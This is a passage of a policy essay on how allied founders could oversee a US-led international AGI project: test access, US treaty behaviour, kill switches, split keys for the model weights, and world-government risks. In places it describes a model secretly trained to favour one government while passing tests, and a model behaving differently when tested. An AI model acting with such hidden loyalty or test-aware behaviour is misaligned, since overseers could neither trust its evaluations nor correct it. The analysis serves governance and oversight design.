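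An AI contractor might also put pressure on Washington. Park and Stone, in *Lobbying for Conditionality*, found that when American financial firms lobbied narrowly on banking issues, IMF programmes tended to contain more financial conditions. Broader lobbying was associated with fewer conditions, so companies do not all push in one direction. The contractor could lobby the US government over deployment while the allies knew only what it had told the board.

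The allies' other rights would not solve this problem. No founder could learn how a model behaves from its piece of the encrypted model weights. A founder that hosted a data centre could measure how much power and computing a training run used, but could not learn from this what the model could do.

Summaries of test results could also mislead the allies. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts. A test of 100 independent attempts has a 37% chance of producing no dangerous help. If the company ran that test three times and showed the board only the best result, the chance of a clean report would be 75%. With 500 attempts and every result disclosed, that chance would be less than 1%.

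The AI's loyalty is harder to test. Even if the members agreed on the AI's values, the company could train it to favour one government in a few rare situations, and it might still pass every ordinary test. To detect this, the allies would need to examine the training data and the records of how the company had changed the model, and even that might not be enough.

The people who write the first testing standards could also have lasting influence. Vidigal (2025) argues in *Not So Member-Driven After All* that GATT's secretariat largely developed the remedies for trade disputes in the 1950s and 1960s, working from a handful of early cases. Almost every trade agreement now contains these remedies. If the contractor drafted the project's first safety tests, later members might inherit the contractor's idea of what counts as safe.

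### Rights that would make a vote informed

Allies could ask for several kinds of access, each of which has a weakness.

| Right | What allies would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the company's testing team | Which tests it ran, changed or dropped | The US government could shut foreign staff out |
| Every test result, well before a vote | Failures as well as successes | The company could choose easy tests |
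| Their own tests on the finished model | How it behaves in cases they care about | The model might behave differently when tested |
| Independent evaluators with access to training records | Whether the company trained in the agreed values | More people would know the project's secrets |

Staff posts have a practical weakness, which is that the US government can block foreign employees' access to models, as it did when it ordered Anthropic's foreign employees cut off from two of them. A treaty would have to exempt the allies' staff from such orders. It should also require the company to give every founder the same technical information it gives the US government, at the same time. Otherwise American officials could question the engineers informally, as the American director questioned the IMF's negotiators, and the other founders would see only the finished proposal.

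Independent evaluators would help most, provided that the United States did not choose them alone. The United States could do so if appointing them were an ordinary decision, and could block their appointment if it were a major one. It would be better to let any four founders appoint a team or order a test without a board vote. Four founders can already block a major decision, and they need to know whether they should.

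The World Bank's evaluation group examines projects after they are finished. An AI project would need its evaluators to report before deployment, and again while the company was using a model for its own research. One per cent of the $167 billion that the eight allies would invest, about $1.7 billion, would pay for a large testing staff. Britain, Japan and South Korea already have government AI safety institutes that could supply some of the people. Many tests require only querying the model, so most evaluators would not need to handle the weights.

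Four allies could get some of this information even without a new right. A model cannot be deployed unless the founders consent, so the allies could refuse every deployment until the company handed over its complete results. Malis and colleagues describe a standard result in economic theory that supports this tactic. If recipients can check the information they are given, they will treat anything missing as bad news, so the sender gains nothing by withholding it. The tactic would not work for training runs or research inside the project, because the United States could approve those alone.

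The 2026 model also suggests that the United States would resist very capable evaluators, since their reports could unite the allies against something it wanted. It would probably object less to tests for dangerous abilities, because it would need to know about those too. It would have the most to lose from a finding that the AI secretly favoured Washington, so the evaluators should be able to send their reports to every founder without approval from the company or the board.

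## Whether the US would join, stay and comply

Access to test results would do little for the allies unless the United States joined the project, stayed in it and obeyed votes that went against it. The United States has joined organisations that gave it a small share of the vote and stayed out of others that offered it a larger share.

### A small vote in ITER

ITER, the fusion reactor in France, is the best evidence that the United States can accept a small share of the votes. The United States has about 9.1% of the votes there, and the European Union has 45.6%. But the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires unanimity for twelve kinds of decision, including the total budget, the division of costs, the choice of Director-General and the admission of new members. Changes to the voting system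 must also be unanimous, and every member must ratify amendments.

Other matters, such as annual budgets and senior posts, go to a weighted vote if members cannot reach consensus. If that vote needed a simple majority, the EU could win with any one partner, and the other six members could outvote it only if they all voted together. The EU would have 84% of the Banzhaf power and the United States 2.7%. The United States probably accepted such a small vote because it had a veto over the decisions that could cost it most.

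The United States also had little to fear from being outvoted. ITER is a research reactor that will not produce electricity, and its members have agreed to publish the results. The US pays about 9% of the construction costs, a share that came to more than $2.9 billion between 2007 and 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). When Congress authorised negotiations in 2005, it demanded full access to the data, a proportionate share of the high-technology manufacturing, protection from other members' cost overruns and a role in all collective decisions, but not a veto.

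The veto also did not keep Congress committed to ITER. Congress had ordered the United States out of an earlier phase of the project in 1998, according to a report from the National Academies Press. The founding agreement took effect in October 2007, and about two months later Congress cut the next US contribution to zero, according to AIP's *ITER* (2008). Senate appropriators were still calling for withdrawal in 2017, according to AIP. The United States was still a member in November 2025.

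### The trade organisation and the Seabed Authority

The 1948 Havana charter of the International Trade Organization (ITO) gave each member one vote. Forethought blames the organisation's failure on the lack of extra votes for Western powers. This can explain only a small part of the failure, because the United States was already applying GATT, where every member also had one vote.

The more important difference was that Congress had to approve the ITO but not GATT. Equal voting was one of many complaints about the ITO's charter. Protectionists thought the charter would open American markets too far, while many businesses that favoured free trade thought it gave other countries too many exceptions. President Truman's government gave up seeking approval in December 1950, before either house had voted.

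President Reagan refused to sign the Law of the Sea treaty, which set up the International Seabed Authority, in 1982 partly because of its voting rules. He objected that the United States would have too little influence over decisions, and that three-quarters of the members could later change the mining rules for everyone. He also rejected limits on production and a duty on companies to share their technology.

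The 1994 agreement met most of these objections. It removed the power to impose new mining rules in this way and promised the United States a seat in the consumers' chamber. It also gave the largest contributors seats on a finance committee that decides by consensus, so the United States would have had a veto over spending.

Better voting rules won over President Clinton, whose government signed the agreement in July 1994, contrary to Forethought's account that the United States still held out for weighted votes. However, the Senate never approved the agreement. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, and in 2012, 34 of the 100 senators declared their opposition, just enough to block it. They objected mainly to paying royalties to an international body and to losing sovereignty.

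| Organisation | US position in the voting | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | 61% of the votes | Joined |
| ITER, 2006 | 9.1%, with a veto on major matters | Joined |
| GATT, 1947 | One equal vote | Joined |
| ITO, 1948 | One equal vote | Never ratified |
| Seabed Authority, 1982 terms | One equal vote, and others could change the mining rules | Refused to sign |
| Seabed Authority, 1994 terms | A reserved seat and a veto over spending | Signed but never ratified |

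The United States is preparing to allow seabed mining without the approval of the International Seabed Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Within days, The Metals Company, which had been exploring the seabed with Nauru's sponsorship, applied for an American permit. In January 2026 the agency that issues the permits began to let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. China and the head of the Authority objected. An AI regulator would face the same problem, because even if its members voted for strict limits on training, companies could continue under American law.

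### American policy in 2025 and 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies, listed in *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026). Thirty-one are UN bodies, and for these the order means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. The United States also left the World Health Organization on 22 January 2026, having earlier given notice. It is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of December 2026.

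Voting rules do not explain why Trump chose to withdraw the United States from these 66 bodies. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, gives members equal votes. The tropical timber organisation splits its votes evenly between producers and consumers. The UN climate convention works by consensus, so the United States could have held up its decisions, but Trump still decided to leave. *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (White House, 2026) gives the official reasons as national interest, security, prosperity and sovereignty. The White House also accused many of the bodies of promoting "global governance", according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). ITER, the IMF and the World Bank are not on the list, though Trump's review of other organisations continues.

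American opposition to UN work on AI hardened over the same period. The General Assembly had created its scientific panel on AI without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, and two countries abstained. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea, five of the eight allies in MacAskill's plan, joined an EU statement welcoming the panel.

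In September, Germany, Canada and other countries called for a global body to oversee AI, as Hallas (2026) reports in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*. The United States did not join them. The next day Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

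He repeated this on 19 November at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, where he said, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). He added that the United States would not allow it. At the same meeting, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

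These statements rule out the United States signing up to a global regulator for now. They less clearly rule out MacAskill's project, which the United States would lead and mostly control. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and several American AI executives have called for a coordinated slowdown, so a later government might take a different view.

### What the United States would gain by joining

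Forethought lists several reasons for the United States to share a project it could run alone. One is that other investors would pay about 42% of the cost of a $1 trillion project. But American companies already raise enormous sums without giving foreign governments a vote, as Anthropic did in its share sale. Congress would still have to find about $578 billion, some 2,400 times what it gave ITER in 2024. Sharing the cost is therefore a reason to prefer a joint project to one the US government funds alone, but a weak reason to prefer it to private development.

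Another reason for the US to join is that an international project could attract more talented researchers. Foreign researchers may not want to help build AGI that only the United States will control, and Forethought thinks some of the best American researchers would also join an international project more readily than a national one. They might also accept stricter security on an international project. This is plausible, but no ally has yet tried to stop its citizens from working for American AI companies.

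Chips are a stronger reason, because the United States depends on several of the proposed founders to make them. But the US government is trying to secure its supply without sharing control. In June 2026 the American official Jacob Helberg hosted a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries in the AI supply chain. He urged partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). If allies supply chips on those terms, they will have little left to offer in exchange for a vote.

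The United States founded Intelsat partly to gain legitimacy. Competition with China could give it a similar motive to join a global AI body, especially if WAICO grows. But the US government currently treats shared control of AI as a threat to its lead.

American leaders' expectations about AI also matter. If they think AI will be about as important as electricity, cost-sharing will matter more to them, but they will have little reason to accept limits on their power. If they expect AI to improve itself very rapidly, they may pay far more for a secure supply of chips, and other governments may threaten far more to get a share of control. MacAskill thinks the first view is more likely to prevail, but that a joint project is more likely under the second.

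A government that expected such rapid progress would also have its strongest reason to go alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safety features for that alternative, in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development.

### Congress and export law

A president who wanted to join would still need support in Congress. A formal treaty would need the same two-thirds vote in the Senate that has kept the United States out of the Seabed Authority. The United States joined ITER without that vote because Congress authorised the project by ordinary law. An ordinary law needs a majority in each house, though opponents in the Senate can usually raise the threshold there to 60 votes.

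Congress would probably attach conditions. It barred spending on construction of the ITER fusion project until 120 days after it received the finished agreement, according to the U.S. Code (2014). It could also withhold money in any later year, as it did with ITER in 2008. Allies could reduce this risk by tying American votes to what the United States had paid, so that a missed contribution would lower its 52% share of the vote.

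US export law may conflict with a joint project. Under the ITER agreement, no member has to transfer equipment or technology if its own export rules forbid it. If an AI treaty copied that clause, American officials could block chip shipments to a data centre in Japan, or stop a German engineer from seeing the training code, whatever the board had decided. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in California.

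Congress can make exceptions for allies. In December 2023 it passed a law to exempt much of the defence trade with Australia and Britain from individual licences, and the exemption took effect in September 2024. But the exemption excluded some of the most sensitive technology, and AGI would probably be more sensitive than anything it covered. The allies should ask for a similar law before they pay their shares.

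Leaving is much easier than joining. Presidents have usually withdrawn from agreements without asking Congress, and Trump needed only a memorandum to begin leaving 66 bodies. Congress has tried to prevent this in one case, with a 2023 law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. No court has tested that law. ITER's founders made withdrawal harder. No member could give notice in the first ten years, a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost, and the EU, as host, cannot withdraw at all. MacAskill's draft has no terms for withdrawal. A similar rule for hosts in his project would bind the United States most tightly, since the country would host half of the computing.

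### Data centres, switches and divided weights

A withdrawal clause cannot stop a government from seizing machines on its own territory, so MacAskill proposes physical safeguards meant to enforce the result of a vote even if the United States wants to ignore it.

Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the United States seized its half, a training run planned for three months on all the machines would take about six months on that half. The United States could make up the difference by taking over private American data centres, and it could stop supplying chips to the allied sites. The allies would still have machines of their own, which they would not have if all the machines were in the United States.

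The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres, but MacAskill does not specify how many must act together. If one leader is enough, New Zealand could stop a training run that the United States had approved with its 52% of votes, and no US government is likely to accept that. If six of the nine must agree, six of the eight allied leaders would have to act together to shut down the data centres in response to an American breach. A requirement of four would match the number of founders that can block a major decision.

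The simplest way to divide the model weights among the founders is to encrypt them with a single key and divide the key, using a technique that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For nine founders and a threshold of six, a computer makes a formula in which k is the key and the other coefficients are random:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives the value of f at a different point. Any six of these values determine the whole formula and therefore the key. Five values are useless, because they are compatible with every possible key. (The computer works with remainders after division by a large prime number, which is what makes this exact.)

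This rule differs from the voting rules because it counts founders instead of votes. Six allies could unlock the weights without the United States, even though no vote can pass without US support. Washington would presumably object. A simple fix would be to require two keys, giving one to the United States and dividing the other so that any five of the eight allies could rebuild it. Unlocking a model would then require the same founders as a major decision.

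| Safeguard | Is it ready? | How the United States could still take control |
|---|---|---|
| Computing split between countries | Yes | Use private data centres at home |
| Remote power switches | Yes, if the host cooperates | Guard the site and rewire the controls |
| Chips that stop unless the founders keep renewing permission | No, still in research | Alter the chips or replace them |
| A divided key for a stored model | Yes | Use a copy made before encryption |
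| Weights that stay protected while the model runs | Partly | Attack the hardware in its own data centres |

The hardest problem is that a model has to be decrypted before anyone can use it. During training, which often lasts months, the machines must be able to read the weights and constantly update them. An engineer acting on government orders could save a copy in that time, and the allies could never prove that no copy existed.

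Some AI chips can already keep data encrypted outside the processor, which would make a model's weights harder to copy, but this protection works best against remote hackers. In October 2025, researchers with physical access to servers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. They could also fake the evidence that Nvidia's AI chips were running in protected mode. A government that held the building and had its own laboratories would have far better tools. It could also do without the weights, because engineers who had trained the model could train another.

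The safeguards are still worth having because together they would make a seizure slower and harder to hide. The United States would have to send people into the data centres, disable the switches and do without its allies' half of the computing power. The other founders would notice at once and could respond by stopping chip supplies. But this works only if a seizure takes longer than their response, and it may not if the stolen model can already do most AI research by itself.

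### If the project became a world government

Forethought argues that the first AGI project could become a world government, assuming people can make AGI do what they intend. The project would have to decide whose instructions the AGI follows, and the obvious answer is its own board's. If the AGI quickly designed far more capable systems, the board would control those too. The board might then be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states and prevent anyone else from developing similar AI. After that, the rest of the world would have only the power that the board chose to give it.

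Forethought calls these examples speculative. The strength of the argument depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much of it the project can achieve without outside help. If progress had to wait for new chips or slow laboratory experiments, rivals would have time to catch up.

A private company's project is the least likely to end up ruling, because the company's government would notice and take it over. Other countries might restrain a project run by one government by threatening war or cutting off chipmaking supplies. A coalition would be harder to restrain, because it would be stronger and could include the whole chip supply chain. Allies that joined would therefore give up much of their power to check the project from outside, and would depend more on their votes and the physical safeguards.

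Forethought wants the founding terms to be temporary because nobody knows how to design a good government for a world with superintelligent AI. People should be able to design a better one after more thought and with AGI's help. If the founders set permanent rules before then, their mistakes could last indefinitely. Even the fixed voting weights that Forethought recommends could become very unfair as populations changed.

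MacAskill's draft contains only a promise of permanent arrangements by a certain date. He goes further in *How to make the future better* and argues that major new institutions of this kind should need reauthorisation after a set period. That would suit the allies better, because the United States could not keep the old terms by refusing to agree on new ones. But the deadline would have force only if the chips also stopped working without the founders' renewed permission, because the host could otherwise keep running the data centres after the treaty ended. Chips that could resist a determined host do not yet exist.

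Forethought has a more modest proposal for the same moment. In its summary, the United States would pause its most advanced development for a month when AI passed certain capability thresholds, and would invite other countries to draft treaties on what should follow. A president might find this easier to accept because it would need no joint project, shared budget or foreign access to the model weights. The other governments would have a month to agree on terms, but could not vote to stop the United States from resuming development afterwards.
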